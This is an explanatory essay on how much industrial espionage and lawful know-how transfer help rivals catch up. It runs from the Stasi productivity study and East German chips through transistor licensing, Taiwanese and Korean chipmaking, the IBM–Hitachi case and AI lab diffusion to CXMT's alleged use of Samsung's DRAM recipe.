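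Stasi evaluators recorded each item's arrival date and source, along with a few keywords. They used about 143,000 different keywords, so Glitz and Meyersson took the 2,000 most common and matched them to industries where they could. An item counted towards an industry if at least one of its keywords belonged there. For example, evaluators tagged one item with optoelectronics, plasma physics, crystal growing and several other terms, so it counted once for electronics and once for chemicals. An item about a bucket-wheel excavator dropped out because none of its keywords was both common and specific enough. Nearly a fifth of all items dropped out for similar reasons.

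About two-thirds of the classified items, 100,279 in all, concerned computers, electronics and office machines. "IBM" was the 29th most common keyword.

### Measuring the gap with West Germany

No statistical office recorded total factor productivity, so Glitz and Meyersson calculated it from figures on output, employment and investment that the researcher Gerhard Heske had reconstructed for East and West Germany. Heske used confidential East German records rather than the published statistics, which officials had often manipulated. He could convert East German prices into West German marks because many of the same goods were sold in East German marks before the monetary union of July 1990 and in West German marks after it.

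For each industry, the logarithm of TFP is

ln A = ln y − α ln k

where A is TFP, y is output per worker, k is capital per worker and α is capital's share of income. Suppose output per worker rises by 9 percent, capital per worker rises by 12 percent and α is one third. The extra capital accounts for 4 percent, so TFP has risen by about 5 percent. Glitz and Meyersson built up the capital stock by adding each year's investment and deducting 6 percent a year for wear. East Germany had no market from which to read capital's share, so they borrowed the shares of ten countries that joined the European Union in 2004.

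The study measures the productivity gap as the logarithm of the ratio of West German to East German TFP. From 1970 to 1989, West Germany was on average about four times as productive as East Germany in machine building and eight times as productive in electronics. These levels are somewhat doubtful, because the same measure shows East Germany's energy and water suppliers as more than 60 percent more productive than West Germany's. But the study relies on changes in the gap, so any error that stays constant over time within an industry cancels out.

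### The regression

The main equation asks whether the gap narrowed more after the Stasi had received more information about an industry:

G(j, t+3) − G(j, t) = ρ · S(j, t)/Y(j, t) + η · P(j, t) − θ · G(j, t) + λ(j) + π(t) + ε(j, t)

- G(j, t) is the log TFP gap in industry j in year t, so the left side is the change in the gap over the next three years.
- S/Y is the number of items received over the previous three years for every million euros of East German output. Its coefficient, ρ, is what the study sets out to estimate.
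- P is West German patent applications per million euros of output, minus the East German figure. It stands in for research, because there are no consistent figures on research spending by industry. Its coefficient is η.
- θ allows for catching up that happens simply because an industry is behind.
- λ(j) absorbs steady differences in growth between industries, and π(t) absorbs anything that affected all industries alike in a given year.
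- ε is whatever remains.

If spying helped, ρ should be negative. In the published version, Glitz and Meyersson estimate it at −0.052. The standard deviation of the inflow (a typical difference from the average) was about 1.4 items per million euros. An increase of that size therefore goes with a 7.3 percentage point smaller gap, the figure in ITIF's summary of the article. Most of the effect seems to come from faster growth in the East. In a parallel estimate for output per worker, East German growth accounts for 0.031 of a total effect of 0.039.

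Ordinary significance tests tend to overstate the strength of the evidence when there are only 16 industries. Glitz and Meyersson used a resampling test suited to small numbers of groups and got a p-value of 0.011 for the main result. If spying had no effect, a result this strong would turn up about once in ninety tries.

### Was spying the cause?

A regression like this can mislead if something else affects both the spying and the gap. When West German companies invented more, informants had more to steal, but the gap also widened, which would hide part of the benefit of spying. The Stasi may also have put more informants into industries that it expected to catch up, which would exaggerate the benefit. Glitz and Meyersson therefore used instrumental variables, which affect the amount of spying but have no other connection to later productivity.

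Glitz and Meyersson's first instrument relies on informants who were already active in 1970. They held each informant's industry and share of the reports at their 1970 values and used these to predict later inflows. Later shifts in the Stasi's priorities within industries cannot affect how this prediction divides the reports among industries. The second instrument relies on informants who stopped reporting. For each one who had been sending more than 20 items a year, they calculated how much the Stasi would have received had that person continued. Informants stopped because they retired, lost their jobs or feared exposure, which mostly had little to do with how fast an industry was about to grow.

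Both instruments give a larger effect than the main estimate does, at −0.072 for the old informants and −0.120 for the departures. But both p-values are about 0.15, so these estimates are too imprecise to rule out no effect. Both instruments are also imperfect, because the Stasi may have placed its people in 1970 with some foresight, and West German counterintelligence may have worked hardest in the industries that were advancing fastest.

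The main estimate barely changes when the three-year periods do not overlap, but it falls by more than a third over one-year and five-year periods, with p-values of 0.11 and 0.30. The effect is no longer distinguishable from zero if the inflow is measured per worker or as a simple count. The main estimate divides the number of stolen documents by output, and there is no obvious reason to prefer that to dividing by employment. There is therefore fairly good evidence that spying helped, but weaker evidence on how much.

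### How large was the gain?

Suppose that in 1989 East German industry had 30 percent of West Germany's TFP. (The number is only an illustration.) Without espionage the ratio would have been 13.3 percent lower:

30 × (1 − 0.133) = 26.0

Two decades of spying would then have added 4 points and left a gap of 70. Without the spying, the gap would have been 74 points, so espionage would have closed about a twentieth of it. According to ITIF's summary, the productivity gap would have been more than 13 percent larger without espionage, but in this example it would have been only about 6 percent larger.

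The gain looks bigger beside East Germany's own growth. The rise from 26 to 30 is a 15 percent increase. East German TFP grew by about 1.3 percent a year, based on a simple average of the industry figures in the published appendix, so the gain from spying equaled roughly eleven years of growth at that pace. This conversion is rough because the average gives small and large industries the same weight. The result is high mainly because growth was slow, and it does not mean that East German engineers got any particular technology eleven years early.

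People still quote different figures from drafts of the study. In the June 2017 discussion paper, Glitz and Meyersson estimated that the gap would have been 6.3 percentage points larger without espionage. *The benefits of industrial espionage*, a summary from the Barcelona School of Economics, says it would have been 9.5 percent larger. ITIF (2020) reported from another draft that East German productivity would have been 10.3 percent lower. The published 13.3 percent replaces these figures, which don't all measure the same thing. The main coefficient changed little between 2017 and 2020, from −0.049 to −0.052, so the larger published figure probably comes more from how the economists projected the effect over two decades than from new evidence about the spying.

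ITIF also repeated an estimate from the draft that the programme returned more than 500 times its cost, with €11 million of spending producing €5.8 billion of benefits. That cost appears to include only the HVA's operating budget. It leaves out what East German industry spent turning the information into products, which in microelectronics was far more than the cost of the spying.

### Which items and industries mattered?

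The published study attributes most of the gain to relatively few high-quality items. From 1980 the Stasi's evaluators graded material on a scale of one to five, and gave the top grade, "very valuable", to 2.8 percent of the items they graded. In the 2017 version, one such item had about seventy times the estimated effect of an average item. This fits common sense, since a complete manufacturing method should be worth more than a stack of brochures. But in the same estimates, low-grade items had a larger effect than those graded "valuable", which makes little sense if the grades measured usefulness. The evaluators had graded only 40 percent of the items, and Glitz and Meyersson had to infer many of the other grades from the informant's average.

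Gains were also larger in industries closer to West German productivity. In the 2017 version, the effect was about twelve times as large in the quarter of cases with the smallest gaps as in the quarter with the largest, where it was not distinguishable from zero. The usual explanation is that an organisation's ability to use outside knowledge, called absorptive capacity, depends on what its people already know.

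On the averages in the published appendix, the four industries with the smallest gaps were food and tobacco, fuel refining, mining, and energy and water. The spies sent very little about these four relative to the industries' size, and their productivity figures look the least believable. Electronics was among the four industries furthest behind. The result about the frontier may be right, but it comes largely from comparing unlike industries, so it is weaker evidence than it seems of how a nearly competitive chipmaker would use a stolen process.

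### Did spying displace East Germany's own research?

The 2017 version also found that East German industries applied for fewer patents after receiving more secret information. Each extra item per million euros of output was associated with 0.115 fewer patent applications per million euros over the next three years, compared with an average of 0.313. On this estimate, a one-standard-deviation increase in spying would have cut patenting by about half. The p-value was 0.074, so the evidence is only suggestive. West German patenting did not change.

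This finding is about patents, not research spending, for which no usable figures exist. A company usually cannot patent a design it copied from the West, so its patents could fall even if its engineers did as much work as before. Domestic research also continued. East German electronics received more stolen information than any other industry, yet it applied for slightly more patents per euro of output than West German electronics did, though its output per worker was much lower.

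Historical research gives more support to the idea that spying displaced East Germany's own research. In *Seduced by Secrets*, a history of the Stasi's technical work, Macrakis argues that the agency overestimated what secrets could do. In remarks to the magazine *Science* that OODA Loop reprinted, she said that easy access to secrets had discouraged investment in research and development over time. East German officials would have counted at least some of this reduced investment as a success. The Stasi estimated that its spying had saved about 75 million East German marks of research spending, but skipping that research also meant losing what people would have learned by doing it.

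### The one-megabit chip

According to *On the way to world class* (Marotz, 2014), an article for the DDR Museum in Berlin, the Central Committee of East Germany's ruling party learned in 1977 that the country was up to nine years behind in microelectronics. The leadership responded with heavy investment and a campaign to obtain Western technology despite the embargo. One of its best buyers was Gerhardt Ronneberger, who ran the trading arm of an electronics combine and also worked for the Stasi.

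*Out of Sight* (2008), a study of Ronneberger's career, describes how he paid the Japanese company Toshiba DM 25 million in 1985 for the equipment and know-how to make 256-kilobit memory chips. Two years later, the CIA exposed Toshiba's sale of advanced machine tools to the Soviet Union. Toshiba feared another scandal and offered to return 95 percent of the money if the East Germans destroyed the evidence, including the chip designs. Ronneberger made copies of the templates, then broke up the copies and dissolved them in acid in front of Toshiba's representatives, while East Germany kept the originals.

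If Toshiba paid what it had offered, the designs cost East Germany almost nothing, but making the chips was expensive. Each 256-kilobit chip cost more than 566 East German marks to produce, while similar chips sold in Western Europe for the equivalent of 18 to 54. The state offered its chips to its own factories for 17 marks to encourage their use. Engineers struggled to build clean enough production rooms, and shortages kept interrupting the work. In all, the programme cost 14 billion West German marks.

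Politics mattered as much as economics. In 1985 Ronneberger negotiated to buy about 50,000 simpler chips from a South Korean company, which agreed to print an East German maker's name on them. His colleague told the Koreans that the real purpose was to "save face before the Politburo", the party's top leadership.

The Politburo approved developing a one-megabit chip in February 1986, according to the German weekly Jungle World. That November Wolfgang Biermann, of the optics and electronics company Carl Zeiss Jena, asked the Stasi for documents and samples of such a chip. Glitz and Meyersson cite Macrakis's reconstruction of what followed. In May 1988 an informant code-named Zelter delivered information on making highly integrated circuits, and in June a sample of a memory chip. On 3 September another informant, Joker, acquired the technology for the one-megabit chip. Nine days later the engineers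 handed their own chip to the country's leader, Erich Honecker.

Joker's delivery came too late to have made much difference to that chip. The designs from Siemens and Toshiba were not much help either. Jungle World reports that they did not fit East German equipment. Zeiss and a Dresden company had to develop much of the production machinery themselves, so the chip, named the U61000, was partly an East German engineering achievement. The one Honecker received may not have been the original. The Heinz Nixdorf MuseumsForum's record of the chip, *Speicherbaustein U61000C*, reports that employees swapped it for a similar one just before the ceremony and that one of them still has the original.

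Toshiba had been mass-producing one-megabit chips for two years by then and was already developing the four-megabit generation. The Dresden research centre made only small quantities of the U61000, and Marotz estimates that each cost about 100 times as much as its Western equivalent. East Germany had cut its lag in producing a working sample from nine years to about two, but it had not caught up at all in mass production, which its machine builders needed.

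### How could spying help on average when the flagship failed?

The statistical study compares East Germany's performance with how it would have done without spies, whereas the chip programme was meant to compete with Japan. Espionage helped East German electronics, but the industry still fell further behind West Germany's. In the 2017 version of the study, West Germany's TFP advantage in the industry grew from 376 percent in 1972 to 416 percent in 1989, and would have reached 562 percent without the stolen information. Meyersson called such spying a way to keep up and "not a strategy to become a world leader".

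Chips are also unusually hard to copy. *Out of Sight* points out that a manufacturer has to master one generation of chips before moving on to the next, and East Germany began mass-producing 16-bit processors seven and a half years after they were introduced in the United States. A stolen chemical formula may be useful as soon as a plant has the right ingredients. According to Macrakis, one of the Stasi's early successes was the "reinvention" of polyurethane. If a few such items produced most of the gain, the average effect could be positive even if thousands of microelectronics documents were worth little.

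The estimate also leaves out any information that arrived after 1986, because the regression relates three years of stolen information to productivity over the next three, and the production figures end in 1989. This excludes the two years with the largest inflows, 1987 and 1988, including the deliveries from Zelter and Joker in 1988.

The study may also miss some of the harm that espionage did to East German industry. The term π(t) removes whatever affected every industry in a given year. If the state cut investment in the rest of industry to pay for chip factories, π(t) would remove most of that damage from the estimate. The 13.3 percent comes from comparing industries that received more secrets with industries that received fewer, then applying the difference to the whole of industry. This method is valid only if spying for one industry did not harm the others, and the microelectronics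 programme gives some reason to doubt that.

Smuggled hardware may also inflate the estimate. Agents such as Ronneberger obtained machines and components along with information. Glitz and Meyersson controlled for official imports in one of their tests, but these exclude smuggled equipment, so some of the gains attributed to documents may have come from hardware.

### Does the result apply to other countries?

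East Germany was an extreme case. Its spies shared a language with their main target, and the embargo blocked many of the legal ways companies usually learn from each other. A stolen document was probably worth more to an East German engineer than to someone who could license the technology, hire its developers or buy the machine. But a planned economy may have been worse than a market economy at turning information into products, which would make the East German estimate too low for other countries. Glitz and Meyersson acknowledge these differences, and that spying has shifted from human informants to hacking, but they think the way stolen information raises productivity may have changed less, especially in centralised states such as China and Russia.

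More recent evidence gives little sign of a similar gain for China. Kao and Tadepalli (2025), in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, studied 164 publicly known incidents of espionage against American companies, about 80 percent of which were meant to benefit China. American exports in the affected industries fell by 60 percent over ten years, but Chinese exports in the same industries did not increase on net. A 60 percent fall seems very large to attribute to stolen secrets, since spies may favour industries where foreign competition is already growing. Still, revenues did not fall in the same way at companies that spies had targeted unsuccessfully, which supports the view that successful thefts did harm.

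The East German study could not have found harm of this kind, because East and West German companies rarely competed for the same customers. Kao and Tadepalli's results also don't rule out a gain in Chinese productivity. A company can use stolen know-how to lower its costs or supply its home market without exporting more, and export figures would not show that gain.

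## How fast does know-how spread without theft?

Much industrial know-how reaches competitors within a year or two, so a thief often gains only a head start. In a survey of 100 American firms that the economist Edwin Mansfield published in 1985, rivals knew of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months on average. They generally had detailed information about what it was and how it worked within about a year. These averages may include some theft, so know-how could spread a little more slowly without it.

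### What imitation costs

A rival that knows how a product works still has to develop its own version. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* summarises a 1981 study of such development, which he carried out with Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner. They collected data on 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the northeastern United States. Competitors had already imitated 34 of them. For the other 14, the innovating firms estimated what imitation would take.

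On average, a lawful imitator spent 65 percent as much as the innovator and took 70 percent as long. Both measures run from the first applied research to the product's launch, and the costs include factory equipment and marketing. But for about half of the products, the imitator's cost was either less than 40 percent or more than 90 percent of the innovator's. For one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as innovation, often because the innovator's work on related products had given it know-how that its patents did not disclose.

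Patents made less difference. The firms estimated that a patent raised the cost of imitation by a median of 11 percent, and by about 7 percent in electronics and machinery. Competitors imitated 60 percent of the successful patented products within four years.

The 70 percent figure counts from the day the imitator starts work, so it does not measure how far the imitator lags behind the innovator. Suppose an innovator takes five years to develop a product. A rival that waits until the product is on sale, then takes 70 percent as long, will be three and a half years behind. A rival that hears of the project after 15 months and starts its own at once will be only 15 months behind, even if it has nothing to copy and needs the full five years. In this example, early news of what a competitor has decided to build shortens the lag more than a finished product to take apart.

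Studies of citations give longer lags. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* found that the most common delay before one firm cited another's work was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. But a citation appears only after someone has built on an idea and written up the result, some time after they learned of it.

### Transistors, watch chips and memory chips

Know-how can spread faster when its owner helps. Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, invented the transistor in 1947 and began licensing its transistor patents on standard terms in 1952. A licence cost $25,000, which Bell credited against later royalties. In April 1952 Bell held a nine-day symposium for licensees. According to the Computer History Museum's *1952*, they also toured Bell's transistor factory in Pennsylvania. Bell published the symposium's proceedings, which engineers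 nicknamed "Ma Bell's Cookbook".

AT&T had two reasons to license its transistor technology on generous terms. The government was suing to break it up, and high licence fees would have drawn attention to its market power. Jack Morton, who led Bell's transistor development, also expected to learn from other companies' improvements.

Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2021), in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, matched 72 of Bell's transistor patents with other companies' patents from the same year and technical field that inventors had cited equally often before 1952. After the symposium, citations to the transistor patents rose by about 135 percent relative to the matched patents. Companies that had attended Bell's symposia had the largest proportional increase in follow-on patenting, which suggests that the training helped. But most of the additional citations came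 from inventors who had not attended. When Bell had to stop charging for these patents in 1956, citations did not rise further, so access seems to have mattered more than price.

Nagler and his colleagues could not tell whether licensing produced more inventions or only earlier ones. But they think Jack Kilby probably would not have invented the integrated circuit by 1959 without licensing. Kilby had learned about transistors on Bell's course when his employer bought a licence.

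In 1976 Taiwan bought a complete manufacturing process for digital watch chips from the American electronics company RCA, through a government research institute called ITRI. ITRI sent more than 30 young engineers to four RCA sites to learn design, manufacturing, testing and packaging (Huang 2024, *A Short History of Semiconductor Technology in Taiwan*). Many had already studied abroad, and most had worked in electronics. Meanwhile, ITRI built a factory in Taiwan, which was producing chips by the end of 1977.

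RCA would guarantee the yield only if Taiwan bought the same equipment RCA used. Taiwanese law required public bidding for such a large purchase, which might have forced ITRI to take different machines. In *Taiwanese IT Pioneers* (Lin 2011), Robert Tsao, one of the trainees, says he got round the law by having a state agency in New York specify the brand. He then spent almost a year under investigation. Tsao had gone to RCA to learn production planning, and he brought back a full set of RCA's management rules, which other Taiwanese chipmakers later used.

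The new factory soon achieved a yield of more than 70 percent, compared with 50 percent at RCA's own factories, according to Asterisk's *The Institute Behind Taiwan's Chip Dominance*. Huang credits the dedication of the engineers and workers. Tsao agreed that the engineers were outstanding but pointed out that their equipment was new.

However, the process was old. It made features 7.5 microns wide when leading American factories had reached 3 microns, according to the Taiwanese publisher Business Next. RCA had helped Taiwan start making chips within about two years, but had not brought it to the frontier. ITRI formed a company, UMC, from part of the factory's team in 1980 and went on to develop newer processes. The Dutch company Philips later offered its technology in return for half of a planned company, TSMC, which is now the world's largest contract chipmaker. ITRI showed that it had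 already mastered some of that technology, and Philips settled for 27.5 percent and paid in cash.

Samsung also licensed its first 64-kilobit memory chip design, used in 1983, from the American company Micron for a few million dollars, according to *FAB / Vol. II*, an online history of the industry. The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Byung-chul's Final Battle, 64K DRAM Developed After 9 Years* reports that this chip cut Samsung's lag behind American and Japanese companies from ten years to four. Samsung made its 256-kilobit chip from the same family of designs. In 1986 its one-megabit chip was about a year behind the Japanese leader's, and in 1988 its next generation was about six months behind.

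The licence explains only part of this progress. Samsung also built factories in six months, when the industry usually took two or three years, and it hired Korean engineers from American companies. One of them, Lee Jong Gil, had a doctorate from Notre Dame and six years' experience at American electronics firms. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that the research centre he now headed had produced the world's first fully working 256-megabit memory chip. By then Samsung had manufacturing secrets of its own, some of which later leaked to China.

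### The IBM secrets case of 1982

In June 1982 the FBI arrested employees of the Japanese companies Hitachi and Mitsubishi Electric on charges of conspiring to take stolen IBM secrets to Japan. Hitachi sold computers that could run IBM's software, and Mitsubishi was about to. IBM had announced a new operating system for its latest large computers in October 1981, so both companies would have to adapt their designs. The Christian Science Monitor's *Spy charges strain US-Japan relations* reported that the buyers wanted design details of IBM's 3081 computer, data on a storage unit and information about how IBM connected its circuits.

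In *The Japanese Conspiracy*, Bentley (1989) read the US House of Representatives a chapter by the writer Marvin Wolf about how the case began. Wolf's book is hostile to Japanese business, but much of his account comes from prosecutors. They alleged that a computer scientist took ten of IBM's 27 secret workbooks on the new computers when he left the company in November 1980, and that his new manager gave copies to Hitachi the following summer. A court later dismissed the charges against both men because the government refused to produce certain documents.

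Hitachi gave itself away when a consultant, Maxwell Paley, offered one of its senior engineers, Kenji Hayashi, a legitimate study of the new computers. Hayashi replied that he already had several volumes of the workbooks and wanted the rest. Paley had worked at IBM for 21 years, and he told a friend there about the reply.

The FBI then used a fake consulting firm, Glenmar Associates, to offer the Japanese engineers what they wanted, with genuine documents that IBM supplied. Hitachi paid $622,000 and Mitsubishi about $26,000. According to Time's *Now, from the FBI*, executives in Tokyo admitted the payments but said their employees had thought Glenmar was a legitimate research firm. Wolf reports that the FBI's recordings show Hitachi's people knew they were breaking the law.

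Hitachi, Hayashi and another employee pleaded guilty in February 1983. The judge fined them $24,000 in total and sent nobody to prison. That autumn Hitachi settled IBM's civil suit by agreeing to return the material, name everyone who had offered it IBM secrets and, for five years, let IBM inspect its new computer products before release. Prosecutors dropped the case against one Mitsubishi technician for lack of evidence, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Hitachi says IBM issue may be met out of court* reported that Mitsubishi would maintain its not-guilty pleas at a trial due that July.

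The secrets could have saved Hitachi some time, but probably not much. Industry analysts thought that adapting to IBM's new system lawfully would take six months to a year. By June 1982, IBM was telling the FBI that much of what Hitachi still wanted would be on sale within a few months. Hitachi had agreed to pay $250,000 for one program that it could soon have bought for $100,000. Getting the secrets a few months early might still have been worth the price, because customers who chose an IBM computer in the meantime would be hard to win back.

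Japan's computer industry had caught up by other means. By November 1960, eight Japanese companies, including Hitachi and Mitsubishi Electric, had initialled agreements to use IBM's basic patents. They paid royalties of 5 percent on computers and 1 percent on components, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Japanese computer manufacturers reach basic patent agreement with IBM* (2020). Most also formed alliances with IBM's American competitors. Hitachi worked with RCA, NEC with Honeywell, and Toshiba with General Electric. Fujitsu had no foreign partner in the 1960s, but in the early 1970s it bought 24 percent of a company founded by Gene Amdahl, the chief architect of the IBM 360.

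The government protected these companies from imports until the mid-1970s and paid for some of their research. In 1975, Fujitsu completed the world's first mainframe built entirely from large-scale integrated circuits, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Brief History*. By 1981, NEC, Hitachi and Fujitsu had all announced computers that were among the fastest in the world.

The dates also count against the theft as the main explanation. By 1979, a year before the alleged theft of the workbooks, IBM's share of the Japanese market had fallen to 27 percent from nearly 75 percent in the 1960s, and Fujitsu had overtaken it there. We can't rule out earlier thefts that nobody discovered. Wolf repeats a former Fujitsu employee's claim that the company had virtually all of IBM's secret documents, but gives no evidence for it.

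Japanese companies did depend on IBM's software. In 1982, IBM accused Fujitsu of illegally copying its operating system, and the copyright dispute went to arbitration. According to Time's *Intellectual Property*, Fujitsu paid IBM $833 million, plus annual fees, to use the software and get a limited look at IBM's programs. The payment suggests that compatibility was worth far more than Hitachi spent on secrets.

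In *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States*, Mansfield later found that Japanese firms developed new products faster and more cheaply than American firms, but apparently only when they built on technology from outside the firm. Japanese firms seem to have been unusually good at using other people's know-how, and most of the know-how in computing was available for a fee.

### How AI research reaches rivals

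AI developers have learned from one another mainly through published papers. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind almost all large language models, in 2017, and anyone could use it. More recent methods have spread within months. In late 2024 the American researcher Keller Jordan and his colleagues published Muon, a new way of adjusting a model's weights during training. In February 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported that its version needed about half as much training compute as the standard method. By July, Moonshot had used another version to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights.

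Chinese developers learn from each other in the same way. DeepSeek published a method of processing long texts with less computation in September 2025, and its competitor Zhipu used it in GLM-5, which came out in February 2026.

Some developers also release their models' weights. Anyone can then run the model, train it further and see how many layers it has and how they fit together. In January 2025 DeepSeek released six small reasoning models that it had built on weights from Meta and the Chinese company Alibaba. That August, OpenAI released the weights of two models, its first open language models since 2019.

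Researchers take know-how with them when they change jobs. California, where many AI companies are based, does not enforce most agreements that forbid employees from joining a competitor. Some researchers move between countries. Wu Yonghui left Google in early 2025 to lead AI research at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Later that year, Tencent appointed Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, as its chief AI scientist.

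Most of DeepSeek's researchers trained outside the United States. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (2025), Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford University traced the careers of about 200 researchers named on five DeepSeek papers. More than half had never left China to study or work, and only about a quarter had any experience at an American institution. The study covers only one company, and a few people with the right experience can teach many others. But it suggests that DeepSeek's absorptive capacity came mostly from Chinese universities and its own research.

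A company can also help its rivals just by showing that something works. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and that performance improved with more training and more time to reason. It kept the details secret and hid the model's full reasoning from users. DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model ten weeks after o1-preview. It released the full version, R1, in January 2025 with a paper explaining its method.

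It is hard to say how much OpenAI's demonstration sped up DeepSeek. DeepSeek published the reinforcement learning algorithm it used for R1 in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, so it was already working on the problem. In a separate dispute, OpenAI suspects that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Within days of DeepSeek publishing its method for R1, researchers at Berkeley reproduced the basic effect in a small model that solved number puzzles, for about $30 of computing.

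The leading American developers now publish much less about how they build their best models. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, training data sources and training compute. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 withheld all of these, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind would hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic rating of how much large AI developers disclose, the average score was 58 out of 100 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025. The two averages are not strictly comparable, because the researchers changed their questions and the list of companies. The index also covers matters such as user data, which would not help a rival build a model.

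Secrecy of this kind probably slows rivals down, though by less than if everyone practised it. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba still publish detailed reports on models close to the frontier, so a new developer can learn a lot from them even if OpenAI and Google publish nothing. Secrecy matters most for methods that only the leaders have discovered. A rival has to rediscover those methods, hire someone who knows them or steal them, so a successful theft could be worth more when the leaders publish less.

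## How much did leaked chip-making secrets help Chinese manufacturers?

The clearest beneficiary is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a Chinese company that makes DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. Soon after CXMT's founding in 2016, former Samsung employees brought it the recipe for Samsung's most advanced memory process. The recipe probably saved CXMT two to three years, although the evidence fits anything from a few months to nearly five years. Other Chinese chipmakers seem to have gained less. Fujian Jinhua lost its American machines before it could start production, and SMIC remains years behind TSMC after paying to settle two trade-secret disputes.

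### Samsung's recipe and the people who moved

Samsung began mass production of 18-nanometre-class DRAM in February 2016, after five years of research that cost 1.6 trillion won, well over a billion dollars, according to *Ten ex-Samsung employees arrested for leaking 10nm-class memory tech to China* (Shaik, 2025). No other company could make such chips at the time. The industry calls every DRAM process from 19 down to 10 nanometres "10-nanometre class", so news reports use both 18 and 10 nanometres for the same technology.

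Engineers call the recipe for a chip-making process a Process Recipe Plan, or PRP. TechSpot's *Chinese memory firm CXMT relied on leaked Samsung technology* (2026) puts Samsung's plan at roughly 600 steps, and other reports give 615 or 620.

CXMT recruited heavily from Samsung. One early recruit, whom Korean reports identify only as Jeon, had spent 28 years there and had worked out the cost of equipping chip factories. The Korean news report *"100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다* (채, 2026) relays much of his story from the newspaper JoongAng Ilbo. The interpreter for CXMT's chief technology officer recruited Jeon. The company offered Samsung engineers at least twice their old pay after tax, and some Koreans joined through a fertiliser company that CXMT had set up. CXMT executives used the code name "Yellow Mountain" for Samsung.

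In August 2016 Jeon and another former Samsung employee presented CXMT's executives with an investment plan called Project Hefei, after the company's home city. Prosecutors describe the plan as a schedule for acquiring Samsung's technology. In their account, CXMT meant to have Samsung's recipe by September 2016 and key engineers by October, finish development in July 2017, and start making 10,000 wafers a month in August 2018. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap to steal Samsung DRAM* took this account from leaked court documents.

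CXMT first tried to reconstruct the process from its engineers' memories. Prosecutors told a court in October 2026 that this version had 536 steps, and that it grew to 615 after CXMT hired a specialist from Korea. If they are right, the engineers' version lacked about one in eight of the later version's steps. *'CXMT 유출 혐의' 전직 삼성맨 2심 징역 5년 선고* (이, 2026), a ZDNet Korea report on the case, describes the specialist as an expert in ion implantation, which embeds charged atoms in silicon. Other reports credit the change to a process designer named Park, who may be the same person. Investigators concluded that Park had copied the process by hand onto 12 pages of a notebook in September 2016, before leaving Samsung. After he joined, CXMT quickly completed its recipe and hardly changed the order of the steps again.

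### What did the courts establish?

Investigators discovered the leak in 2022 while looking into a different one. They searched a server in a case about machines that deposit thin films on chips, and found a presentation file with photographs of Samsung's recipe. The case involved Kim, a former Samsung department head who had run the first phase of development at CXMT. The prosecutions that followed stood like this in autumn 2026:

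| Person | Role | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Kim | CXMT's first head of development | Seven years at trial, six on appeal; in February 2026 the Supreme Court sent the case back |
| Bang | Employee of a partner company | Two and a half years at trial |
| Jeon | Planned CXMT's spending on equipment | Seven years at trial, five on appeal |
| Park | Allegedly copied the recipe | Never tried; reportedly in China, under an Interpol red notice |
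| Ten others | Included CXMT's second head of development | Indicted in 2025; most deny knowing that the recipe was stolen |

Prosecutors had sought sentences of 20 years for Kim and 10 for Bang, DIGITIMES reported in February 2025. The Supreme Court sent Kim's case back because the lower court had not ruled separately on acquiring, using and passing on the secrets. The July newspaper headline *‘수십조원 피해’ 메모리 기술 유출, 고작 징역 6년4개월… 국민 90% “처벌 강화해야”* (유, 2026) gave the sentence for the leak as six years and four months, which may be Kim's new term.

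In April 2026, the Seoul Central District Court convicted Jeon, finding that he had conspired with others and used Samsung's technology knowing that it had leaked. The judges also doubted that Samsung had paid its staff enough for keeping its secrets, and counted this in Jeon's favour. Wccftech's *Former Samsung Engineer Gets 7 Years in Prison* reports that he allegedly received 2.9 billion won, or about $2 million, from CXMT.

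Jeon denied the charges throughout his trial. In August 2026 he testified that CXMT's chief executive and chief technology officer had planned from the start to develop DRAM by stealing Samsung's recipe. He said the company had no research facilities when it was founded and "no intention of developing technology through its own research", as reported in Tom's Hardware's *CXMT planned to use stolen Samsung IP to develop its DRAM*. On 9 September he admitted wrongdoing on appeal, apologised to Samsung and said he had been "100 percent" certain that the recipe was Samsung's.

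Jeon based his certainty on how CXMT spent money. In 2018 it ordered about 1.5 trillion won of equipment at once. A company unsure of its process would buy a few machines first and test them, and Jeon said nobody would take such a risk without a recipe that was sure to work. This is a reasonable inference from someone who had planned factory spending for decades, but he did not witness the copying. He told the court in October that he knew nothing about 18-nanometre technology, because his experience at Samsung had ended at 40 nanometres.

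Jeon also had a reason to cooperate. On 22 October the Seoul High Court cut his sentence to five years, partly because he was helping to establish the facts in another CXMT case. At his trial he had argued that former Samsung engineers could rebuild the recipe from memory, but on appeal he called that impossible. Most of the other defendants still make his earlier argument, that Korean engineers developed the process by pooling their experience.

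The photographs are harder to explain away, and so is the recipe's sudden growth, if prosecutors have described it correctly. The evidence that Samsung's secrets reached CXMT is therefore strong. The evidence that CXMT's top executives ordered the theft is weaker, because in the public reports it rests largely on Jeon's word.

CXMT declined to comment on the indictments when Yang, a Reuters reporter, contacted it in December 2025. A week after prosecutors announced them, the company published a prospectus for its stock-market listing under its Chinese name, 长鑫科技. The prospectus, *招股说明书* (2025), attributes CXMT's core technology to its own research and innovation. In it, the company also warned investors that its own secrets might leak through departing staff or outside theft.

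### How many years did the recipe save?

In September 2019, about a year behind the Project Hefei schedule, CXMT announced production of its first DRAM chips, on a process it called 19-nanometre. Samsung had started producing this class of chip three years and seven months earlier. Korean prosecutors date CXMT's mass production of the class to 2023, which makes the lag about seven years. They may be referring to a later version of the process, or to when CXMT began making the chips in large numbers.

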